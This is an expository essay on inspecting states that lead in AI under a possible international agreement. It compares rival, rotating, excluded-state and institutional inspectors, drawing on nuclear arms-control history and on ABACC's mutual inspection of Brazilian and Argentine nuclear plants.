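# Inspecting the leading AI states: rivals, rotating national teams and excluded states as inspectors

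## Who could inspect the states that lead in AI, and why would anyone ask them to accept it?

In arms control, inspection means that one party to an agreement sends people onto another's territory to check that the other is complying. Since the mid-twentieth century, states have opened missile factories, nuclear plants, chemical works and Antarctic stations to foreign inspectors. No treaty yet gives inspectors similar rights over artificial intelligence, but several groups of researchers have drafted agreements that would depend on such rights. The most capable AI systems come from companies in a very few countries, chiefly the United States and China, and most other governments know little about what is being built there beyond what the companies choose to publish.

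A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Its developer creates it in a training run, using many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to process text, images and other data and adjust the numbers inside the model until it performs well. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, measured in chips or in FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic). An AI data centre is the building that houses the chips and their power supply, cooling and cabling.

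People think AI development can be inspected mainly because training the most advanced models takes so much computing power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of its later GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. Runs of that size need conspicuous buildings, and they need chips from a supply chain in which many steps have only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield acknowledges that the case for inspection would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made giant data centres unnecessary.

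### What everyone else would have to take on trust

Proposals differ in whom they restrict. Under Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", which copies the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), only states that comply with an international agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. Belfield also considers a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further. It would forbid everyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and would require approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which was worth about $500,000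 in 2025.

The limits in that draft bind all parties alike, but the United States and China would be the initial members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. The two states with the strongest AI industries would therefore also judge compliance, including their own.

Nuclear diplomacy offers a close parallel. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons must accept international inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers have no such duty. When Washington and Moscow later limited their missiles, they inspected each other. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers at which participants from non-nuclear states objected to this arrangement. When two nuclear powers inspect only each other, all other states must take their compliance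 on trust. The objectors' governments had given up nuclear weapons in reliance on other states' promises, and they had no means of their own to check whether those promises were being kept.

A leading AI state would accept inspection mainly so that it could inspect its rivals in return. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is also under constraint. An American government that holds back its own companies will want to know that China is holding back too, and it can hardly demand entry to Chinese data centres while it bars Chinese inspectors from its own. Leading states have less reason to accept inspectors from excluded states, which can offer little in return beyond signing the agreement and promising not to host hidden data centres or resell chips.

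Official diplomacy is still some way short of inspection. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called for more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Days later the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Each government would still choose what to report through such a channel.

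### Declarations, satellites and visits

Such reports are a kind of declaration, a state's own account of what it has and does. Nearly every inspection system starts from declarations, because inspectors need something to compare with what they find. But declarations are also the easiest thing to falsify. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that self-reporting by AI companies does not replace external oversight.

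Mayhew and colleagues distinguish between incorrect declarations, where a listed plant holds more than the state says, and incomplete ones, where the state leaves a plant off the list. The distinction mattered in Iraq, which ran a clandestine weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated, until 1991, on declared material at declared sites. A government could similarly declare forty AI data centres accurately and omit a forty-first.

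National technical means are the satellites and other methods a state uses to watch another without entering it. They help with completeness, and for a long time they were all the superpowers would accept. The United States and the Soviet Union at first discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. Their 1963 treaty therefore banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance, and underground testing continued.

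*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods for monitoring AI from outside that need little or no permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Chips give off a lot of heat, which infrared cameras can detect. But a determined cheat could put the data centre underground, pump the heat into a large body of water, build next to a power plant to hide the electricity use, or split the work among smaller sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise treats satellite images as most useful when combined with visits to suspect sites.

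Even after inspectors find a data center, they may not be able to tell what its chips are doing. The same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, or answer customers' questions. Wasil and colleagues doubt that even an inspector inside the hall could detect a forbidden training run unless the chips kept some log of their activity. The case for inspectors therefore has to be more modest. They can count chips against the declaration, open locked doors, interview staff, and install seals or cameras that stay behind when they leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, and that greater physical access can often substitute for them. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by American, Chinese and other authors,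 also stress that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need testing.

### The candidates

A rival is the obvious inspector because it has the strongest motive to find a violation, but it also has the strongest motive to steal secrets. Under mutual inspection, the parties check each other using their own nationals. Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear plants this way through their joint agency, ABACC, and the parties to the Open Skies Treaty conducted observation flights over one another's territory.

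A rotating national team comes from one country or group of countries and serves a fixed term before another replaces it. Rotation prevents any single government from controlling the findings for long, and a later team could expose what an earlier one overlooked. The drawbacks are that each new team has to learn the sites afresh and that more governments see inside them over the years.

Under outsider inspection, the inspectors come from the states that the agreement excludes from the technology. These states have the most to lose if the few allowed to have it abuse their position. But the agreement exists partly to keep the technology away from the excluded states, and some would struggle to find people who could tell a training run from ordinary use.

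The usual alternative to all three is an international inspectorate, a standing body whose inspectors work for it rather than for a government. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has about 100 inspectors. Euratom, the European nuclear community, is a regional version that inspects civil plants even in nuclear-armed France. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, which supplies the IAEA and OPCW figures, also identifies pay as a problem. Inspectors at those two bodies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

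### Whose doubts is the inspector meant to settle?

Much of the argument over who should inspect runs together two purposes that call for different people.

One purpose of inspection is to assure a rival that it is not being overtaken in secret. The rival is a single government with large intelligence services, and it is inclined to doubt what it is told. It cares most about undeclared projects and about finding them early, since a late discovery may be worthless. A third party's certificate will not reassure it much unless its own people took part in the inspection. Scher and colleagues accept this. They expect every party to want assurance against secret AI projects, and their draft gives special support to independent verification by the United States and China, each to its own satisfaction.

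The other purpose is to assure excluded states that the leading states are not abusing their privilege. These governments are not in the race, so it matters less to them if one side gains a lead of a few months. They want to know whether the leading states are staying within the agreed limits and whether they are using the permitted systems against everyone else.

Mutual inspection by rivals already does part of this second job. If China breaks the rules alone, American inspectors have every reason to say so, and excluded states will hear about it. But rivals cannot protect excluded states against collusion. Washington and Beijing might both decide that the limits are inconvenient, or one might find a violation and agree to stay silent in exchange for something else. In either case, the mutual inspections could run perfectly without the rest of the world learning anything from them.

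The two audiences may not need to see the same things, either. At a workshop described by Mayhew and colleagues, participants considered a system of electronic "passports" that would track individual warheads. They asked whether non-nuclear states needed the full contents, or whether totals and hashed data (a mathematical fingerprint of the record instead of the record itself) would be enough. Mayhew and colleagues treat "sufficient confidence" as a political standard, not a technical one. If that is right, evidence that gives one government confidence won't automatically do the same for another.

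### What the treaty record can tell us

Past arms control agreements give some idea of whom states have been willing to accept as inspectors. The best collection is a database at Uppsala University, described in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. A working group led by the peace researcher Magnus Öberg built the database and released the first version in June 2024.

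In an analysis from a research sprint in April 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the database to examine 99 verified compliance mechanisms, or separate provisions for checking, in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They distinguish three inspector models. In the party-on-party model, states inspect each other. In the agreement-established model, the treaty creates a new organisation to inspect them, and in the delegated model, the parties use inspectors from an existing organisation. Party-on-party inspectors account for 95% of the mechanisms in bilateral treaties, and institutional inspectors, meaning those from either kind of organisation, account for 4.9%. The institutional share rises to 47.4% in multilateral treaties.

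*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same 99 mechanisms but counts 31 agreements, where the other team counts 33. It gives raw numbers for the bilateral treaties, and the rest of the table is calculated from its percentages.

| Type of agreement | Party-on-party | Institutional | All mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | 58 (95%) | 3 (5%) | 61 |
| Multilateral | 20 (53%) | 18 (47%) | 38 |
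| Total | 78 (79%) | 21 (21%) | 99 |

The table shows that inspection by other states, using their own people, is the most common arrangement on record. It has a slight majority even in multilateral treaties, where one might have expected international civil servants to do most of the inspecting.

The counts don't support much more than that. They record what states wrote down, so a provision that caught cheats counts the same as one that nobody ever used. Each mechanism is counted separately, so a treaty with many kinds of inspection counts many times, and a few very detailed American-Soviet agreements probably weigh heavily in the bilateral row. The sample is also selective. An Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) analysis of all 128 agreements in the database, from 1817 to 2021, found that 40% of the regulated weapons had no oversight.

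The coding is a bigger problem for choosing among inspectors of AI. The "party-on-party" category includes a rival, a friendly neighbour and a state without the technology, and rotating teams have no category of their own. It is also unclear how to classify an AI agreement between two leading states and more than a hundred excluded ones, which would be multilateral in form but largely bilateral in substance. The two Uppsala teams drew different advice from the same data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a purpose-built international inspectorate, because they think nobody could coordinate hundreds of mutual inspections and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories by governments and build the international body later.

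One pattern does favour institutions, though it rests on a small number of cases. Chennery and colleagues found that institutional bodies account for only 21% of all mechanisms but conduct 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, the adversarial kind that starts from a suspicion. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that states tend not to invoke formal challenge inspections when the suspect has a great power as its patron. That warning bears on AI, where the suspect would itself be a great power.

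A third paper, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), scored the strength of agreements' checks from 0 to 100, using such things as depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically. The American-Soviet and American-Russian treaties scored highest, with START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear arms, at 58.7. Open Skies scored 36.5 and the Antarctic Treaty 17.4. The team chose the weights itself, and the score rewards the number of mechanisms, so long bilateral treaties do well partly because of how the scale was built. Still, the paper's explanation is plausible. Washington and Moscow got thorough inspection because they had equal reason and equal ability to demand it. The United States and China might meet that condition in AI, but excluded states would not, since they have no frontier laboratories to open in return.

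## Why do states refuse inspection even when they want the agreement?

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to calm public fear of nuclear testing. That December, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy and dropped his absolute opposition to on-site inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Inspectors would sometimes have to visit a site because seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered two or three visits a year. The United States had suggested 20 in 1960 and had come down to seven by February 1963, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, but the two sides got no closer than that.

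On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, saw no use in arguing. According to his telegram, quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, he and his British colleague offered to settle for a partial ban without inspection. This became the 1963 treaty, which did not cover underground tests.

In the test-ban talks, the Soviet Union was willing to admit three inspections a year but refused seven. It cited espionage, having complained in 1961 that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The Americans answered that with fewer than seven visits, the Soviets could hide underground tests below five kilotons, as *The Harvard Crimson*'s *Towards a Test Ban* reported at the time. Neither figure came from a seismologist. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes each as a political judgement about how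 much doubt a government should accept, and Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many visits they needed. Four more visits a year would probably not have told Western intelligence very much, so the dispute is an imperfect example of fear of spying, though the resulting treaty fits a recurring pattern in the history of arms control.

### Enough access, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give the fullest account of this refusal. They reason that arms races are expensive, so two rivals should both gain from an agreement that leaves them in the same relative position without the expense. They think the usual explanation for the lack of such agreements, that each side fears the other will cheat, can't be the whole story, because a state that intends to comply could prove it by letting the other side inspect.

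Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse inspection because it can reveal too much. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, which they call the transparency requirement. But it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement, which they call the security requirement. If satellites and spies can meet the transparency requirement from outside, the two states can make a "closed deal" without admitting inspectors. Otherwise they need an "open deal", with inspectors or some other form of cooperation. An open deal is possible only if the least access that deters cheating is no more than the most access the inspected state can safely give.

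In their model, state B might arm and state A monitors it. B will comply with a closed deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here τ is the chance that A detects an attempt to arm, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within one period, and k is what the attempt costs B. W is B's expected payoff once armed, and V is its expected payoff if punished. S is the surplus that the agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and δ discounts the future. The left-hand side is the reward A can offer B for good behaviour, multiplied by the chance that B loses it by cheating. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. The faster B could arm, or the more it would gain by arming, the higher τ has to be.

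Opening state B to inspection makes it easier for state A to check whether B is complying with a deal, but it also improves A's prospects in a conflict. Inspectors checking a base for banned weapons may learn how to attack it. A may promise not to use such knowledge, but B can't hold A to the promise, so B limits access. A then can't tell whether B is complying. In this model, a state may turn inspectors away even if it isn't hiding any banned weapons.

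### What happened in Iraq, between the wars and in the Cold War

Iraq is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors went in to confirm that the country had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing visits. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman trace the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The palaces he lived in were large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. The United States was trying to organise his removal, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

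Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could easily count them. To check on air forces, inspectors would have had to enter factories that also made civilian aircraft. Britain resisted inspection partly because it had let its stocks of war material run down, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Exposure would have been most embarrassing in front of France, a friend that was relying on a British guarantee against German attack.

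The talks on intermediate-range missiles offer the most useful comparison, because the United States and the Soviet Union first failed to agree and then succeeded. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for access to a single missile factory and devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of others. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. The two sides signed in 1987. The sensor can't explain the whole change, because Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power by then.

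Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over two centuries. The figure shows how important the cases are, not how much military spending was caused by fear of inspection. The evidence is thinner for the Soviet side than for the American side because fewer internal Soviet documents are available.

Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American research organisation CNA, finds that uncertainty about verification hampered the test-ban talks of 1958 to 1961, but so did domestic pressure to resume testing and each side's wish to win over world opinion. Coe and Vaynman argue, however, that hawks can block an agreement only because nobody can offer them monitoring intrusive enough to settle their doubts. That seems too quick, since some opponents would find new doubts.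 New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* summarises Vaynman's later book, which gives domestic politics a larger role and argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make agreements possible.

A different objection is that governments often want something other than mutual restraint. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side as three aims that negotiators have pursued. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government bent on superiority should prefer to get it by negotiation, which is less expensive. But that requires a rival willing to accept a weaker position, and few are. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, goes further and doubts that hostile states will ever limit capabilities they consider critical. If so, the trade-off explains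 only the failures in which both sides wanted an agreement, and it is hard to know how many there were.

### Why reactors are easier to inspect than spacecraft

How severe the trade-off is depends a good deal on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to get closer when the uses look alike, and if the technology is widely used, getting closer also shows them much else about the armed forces and the economy.

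They apply these two measures to 29 cases, drawn from 24 weapons technologies. Some technologies count more than once because they changed over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States relied on intelligence or tightly restricted visits. |
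| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Agreements possible, usually narrow or with close inspection. | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. Almost no agreements. |

Nuclear technology shows why the second measure matters. The same enrichment plant can supply a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial activity, so a visitor learns little there about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but they raised no security concern beyond the civil nuclear programme.

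Spacecraft were a harder case because, by the 1970s, a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armed forces and businesses were coming to depend on satellites. During talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could disclose too much. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement.

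Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same category and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable", but there are reasons to be less sure. Their data leave out technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, so their forecast for AI extrapolates from drones and satellites. The forecast also concerns limits on military AI, which would require inspectors to work out what a system is for. Under a limit on training compute, they would need to establish only how large a run is. Size is easier to observe than purpose, though still not easy, as Wasil and colleagues' doubts about inspectors in data centres suggest. Vaynman and Volpe's other worry applies fully to compute limits, because one cluster may serve a company's customers, its researchers and an intelligence agency.

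### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two states, a leader and a follower, consider an agreement to limit AI training. A state that cheats gains 10 if nobody notices and loses 40 if it is caught. If p is the probability of detection, cheating does not pay when

10(1 − p) ≤ 40p

which gives p ≥ 0.2. At exactly 0.2, the expected gain and the expected loss are both 8.

Suppose inspectors need to see certain chip records and enter certain halls to reach that probability. The leader loses 6 from the information this access leaks, while the follower loses only 2 because it has less worth copying. The agreement itself is worth 5 to each.

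| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the agreement | 5 | 5 |
| Loss from leaked information | 6 | 2 |
| Net result | −1 | 3 |
| Net result if the leader's loss falls to 4 | 1 | 3 |

The follower signs, but the leader refuses, even though it wants the agreement and has no plan to cheat. Both would sign if better procedures cut the leader's inspection losses from 6 to 4. An information barrier, which shows the inspector only an agreed answer, is one way to do this. A concession from the follower would also work. Signing would leave the follower 3 better off and the leader 1 worse off, so a concession worth 2 would leave each 1 better off.

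The required probability of detection also depends on the penalty for cheating. Daley points out that inspectors who discover a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model give their government information but no warning. If late discovery reduced the cheat's loss from 40 to 10, the required probability would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and the inspectors would have to ask for more access.

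The example treats the harm from leakage as fixed, but in Coe and Vaynman's model the harm comes from what the other side may do with the information, so it depends on who the inspector is. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could avoid the trade-off entirely if it reported only whether the state was complying. Both sides would have to believe that it would report a violation honestly and that neither rival had planted spies in it.

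### Better analysis helps the inspector and the spy

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies this history to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each would have to declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other monitor it. Daley takes one warning from Coe and Vaynman, that evidence of compliance comes mixed with secrets, and another from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, that politicians decide how much evidence is adequate. In the test-ban debates, opponents stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could always pick the most alarming ones.

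*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) warns that improvements in monitoring can also improve spying. AI makes this problem more pressing. Software that can find a forbidden training run in chip records might also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images and hiring data, the records might show when the next model is due. The inspected state also has to consider what future software could extract from records it hands over today.

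Daley thinks these problems make one another worse. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents use the doubt to demand stricter checks, and stricter checks revive the fear of spying.

Better analysis could make an agreement less likely. With the same invented numbers, suppose new software lets inspectors reach the 0.2 threshold with half the records. If it also extracts three times as much from each record, the leader's loss rises from 6 to 9, making an agreement harder to reach. If it extracts only a third more, the loss falls to 4 and the leader signs. The software therefore reduces the leader's loss only if it cuts the number of records inspectors need by a larger factor than it increases what they learn from each one. Nobody has measured either factor for a real agreement.

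However, inspection harms a state's secrecy only to the extent that it reveals more than a rival can already find out. If AI allows Chinese or American intelligence to infer a laboratory's schedule from public traces alone, the inspectors' records give away less that is new. Similarly, during the Cold War, satellites gave each side a better view of the other from outside, which helped make it possible to limit long-range missiles without inspectors.

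### Would a leader that expects to win accept monitoring?

Daley adds that monitoring appeals to both sides only if neither expects a temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leader that expected a monopoly would have no incentive to take part, because warning its rival would weaken its advantage.

Coe and Vaynman's model seems to contradict him. They show that if monitoring reveals nothing useful beyond compliance, a deal is always possible, even when one side could quickly acquire a decisive weapon, because the other side can offer it concessions not to. In a second invented case, the winner of an AI race gains 100, the loser loses 100, and each side spends 10 on racing. Both believe that the leader has a 90% chance of winning. Racing is then worth 90 − 10 − 10 = 70 to the leader and 10 − 90 − 10 = −90 to the follower. If an agreement to stop is worth 5 to each, the leader will want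 a concession of at least 65, and the follower would be better off conceding anything less than 95 than racing. With even odds, racing would be worth −10 to each, and both would stop without any concession.

Daley's condition is too strong as a general rule, because a confident leader has a reason to accept monitoring if it is offered enough in return. The condition is much more plausible for the agreement he describes, in which two states only exchange warnings and neither compensates the other. It is also hard to imagine what China or the United States could offer that would be worth a lasting monopoly, or how the leader could be sure that the compensation would continue once it had let its lead shrink. None of the negotiations that Coe and Vaynman examine in detail involved a leader in that position, so the historical record doesn't settle the question.

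A leading state may refuse even when it expects to gain much less than a monopoly. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China is behind in foundation models and in the hardware to run them, and so gains if everyone else slows down. By that reasoning, the United States should refuse even if it expects China to catch up eventually. But such a lead is worth far less than a monopoly, so the follower has a better chance of compensating the leader with concessions on other issues.

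The harder problem for AI is that the model assumes monitoring reveals nothing else, which is least likely to be true when the lead is most valuable. An inspector who learns the layout of a missile factory does not acquire a missile, but an AI inspector might leave with the model weights, and one who learns how a laboratory trains its systems gains part of the lead.

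## How do Brazil and Argentina inspect each other?

Argentine engineers have inspected Brazil's nuclear plants since 1992, and Brazilian engineers have inspected Argentina's. They do so for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), the only two-country nuclear inspectorate in the world. Its rarity is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's argument that rivals fear what inspectors might learn. ABACC is probably the best evidence on permanent mutual inspection of an advanced technology, although the two countries had largely stopped being rivals by the time inspections began.

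### From a quarrel over dams to a joint agency

In the 1970s neither country belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both considered unfair. Both were building nuclear industries, partly outside international inspection, and each was suspicious of the other's intentions. Their worst quarrel was over a huge dam that Brazil and Paraguay planned at Itaipu on the Paraná River, which Argentina feared would leave too little water for its own project downstream. According to *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history based on Brazilian, Argentine and German archives, Brazil's President Ernesto Geisel wrote by hand in 1974 that nuclear cooperation would have to wait for "the resolution of pending issues", including Itaipu.

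Engineers from Brazil and Argentina were already talking in the early 1970s. A Brazilian engineer visited Argentina's Atucha power plant in 1973, and a delegation from Brazil's War College followed in 1974. The plant's director, Jorge Cosentino, told his visitors that the two countries could learn from each other because Argentina had chosen reactors that run on natural uranium and Brazil preferred enriched uranium. He also thought that open cooperation would counter foreign accusations that either country wanted a bomb.

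Outsiders proposed mutual checks well before the two governments did. In 1974 West German diplomats, whose country hoped to sell Brazil eight reactors, suggested a regional inspectorate called SUDATOM, modelled on Europe's Euratom. Brazil was not convinced, and the idea lapsed. In 1977 Paul Findley, a US congressman, proposed that Brazil and Argentina renounce nuclear explosives and monitor each other's plants on site. The Argentine foreign ministry liked the plan, partly because it might ease a dispute over safeguards with Canada, a major nuclear partner. Brazilian officials dismissed it as one man's initiative, and the Carter administration was also sceptical.

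Findley's plan was close to what the two countries adopted fourteen years later, so its design can hardly explain why it failed in 1977. The main changes in between were political. Brazil, Argentina and Paraguay settled the dam dispute in 1979, and the military presidents of Brazil and Argentina signed a nuclear cooperation agreement the next year. In 1982 Argentina went to war with Britain over the Falklands (Malvinas). Brazil was officially neutral, but it took over Argentina's consular work in Britain, gave the Argentine navy logistical help and made it harder for British warships to refuel. After the war, both countries' armed forces began to plan for threats from outside the continent instead of war with each other.

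Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, proposed mutual inspections almost as soon as Brazil had a civilian president. He and Brazil's José Sarney set up a joint nuclear commission in November 1985, and in 1987 and 1988 they toured each other's enrichment plants, which both countries had built in secret. In 1986 Argentina also revived the name SUDATOM for an organisation that other Latin American states could join, but that plan also failed. Sarney faced resistance from his military and left the formal agreement to his successor, Fernando Collor, who signed it with Argentina's Carlos Menem in July 1991.

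ABACC was a late addition. The experts who drafted the inspection system had expected Brazil's nuclear commission to inspect Argentine plants and Argentina's to inspect Brazilian ones. During the talks they realised that any anomaly would then become an accusation by one government against the other. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian safeguards expert who later became ABACC's Secretary, recalls that the two governments created a separate organisation to handle such cases. Another Brazilian expert compared it to cotton placed between two crystals. ABACC also served as a buffer between the two countries and the IAEA, which many Brazilians suspected of enabling industrial espionage.

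Brazil and Argentina came closer than any other states to pure mutual inspection but decided against it. Each country's nationals inspect the other, but they report to a body that both governments own.

### What an inspection consists of

Inspectors begin with the accounts. Under the Common System of Accounting and Control, each country divides its plants into zones and reports to ABACC on the nuclear material in each one. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, describes three kinds of report. One lists changes in stock over a period such as a month, another lists everything physically present on a given date, and the last strikes a balance, typically for the year:

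material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely exactly zero, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes and filters. An inspector has to judge whether the gap is too large for these causes to explain.

ABACC's inspectors then check the reports against the plants. They audit records, count items, measure material with portable instruments, take samples, and fit seals and cameras that keep working after they leave. Most of these visits are routine, but some are unannounced. ABACC may also demand a special inspection, with access to additional places, when it thinks a country's information and the routine visits are not enough.

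A commission with two members from each country governs the agency. A secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians works under it. One country supplies the Secretary and the other the Deputy Secretary, and the two swap posts every year. Most technical jobs in the secretariat are also paired, with one official from each country.

Each government nominates inspectors who work in its nuclear industry. The commission appoints them, and the secretariat calls them up for particular missions, always in the other country. They write their report at ABACC's headquarters in Rio de Janeiro, and the agency sends its assessment to the authorities of the country they inspected. Sonia Fernández Moreno, one of ABACC's directors, sees the inspectors' expertise as the great advantage of this system. In an interview in *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap 2022), she said that ABACC's teams know the plants they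 visit well, while IAEA inspectors may not know a particular technology in detail.

ABACC can't afford its own laboratories, so it uses existing ones in Brazil and Argentina. An Argentine laboratory may analyse a Brazilian sample, or the reverse, so the inspected country doesn't necessarily test its own material.

The IAEA inspects the same plants under an agreement with Brazil, Argentina and ABACC that has been in force since March 1994. The two agencies often inspect together and share equipment, including many of the cameras and a computer program for auditing records, but each must reach its own conclusion. If the IAEA found a violation, it would refer the case to the UN Security Council. IAEA inspectors at first doubted that ABACC could do serious technical work, and Marzo says it took three years to persuade them.

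The IAEA's presence also guards against collusion. In the 1980s some American and European observers worried that Brazil and Argentina might build a bomb together, and mutual inspection alone could not have ruled that out. ABACC's inspections reassure the two countries about each other, but other states need the IAEA's inspections as well.

### A small agency with part-time inspectors

The 2020 figures in this table come from Dunlap, the 2024 figures from ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), and the 2025 figures from ABACC's website.

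| | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 114 | 112 | 119 |
| Visits to check plant design | 70 | 61 | not listed |
| Facilities covered | 77 | 75 | 75 |
| Samples taken | 34 | 49 | 45 |

ABACC's budget was about $5 million a year as of 2018, or roughly $65,000 per facility, and Brazil and Argentina each pay half. The agency devoted 889 inspector-days to its work in 2020. The 2024 report gives 543 inspector-days of actual inspection and 1,222 for which inspectors were available. The 2020 figure could be either kind, so it isn't safe to infer a trend.

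The same rules apply to both countries, but in 2024 inspectors spent 387 days in Brazil and only 156 in Argentina, even though Argentina has twice as many facilities (50 against 25). One reason is that inspectors had to be present almost continuously from April to September while Brazil's Angra 2 power plant moved spent fuel into dry storage. Fifteen of the year's 17 unannounced inspections also took place in Brazil. Brazil doesn't seem to resent this imbalance, perhaps because everyone can see that it results from what is in the plants.

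The inspectors work for ABACC part-time. In 2024 it called on 28 of the 47 Argentines and 27 of the 53 Brazilians on its list. The Argentines averaged about 14 days of inspection each and the Brazilians about six. For the rest of the year they work in their own country's nuclear industry, where anything they learned about the neighbour's technology could be useful.

### Screens around the centrifuges

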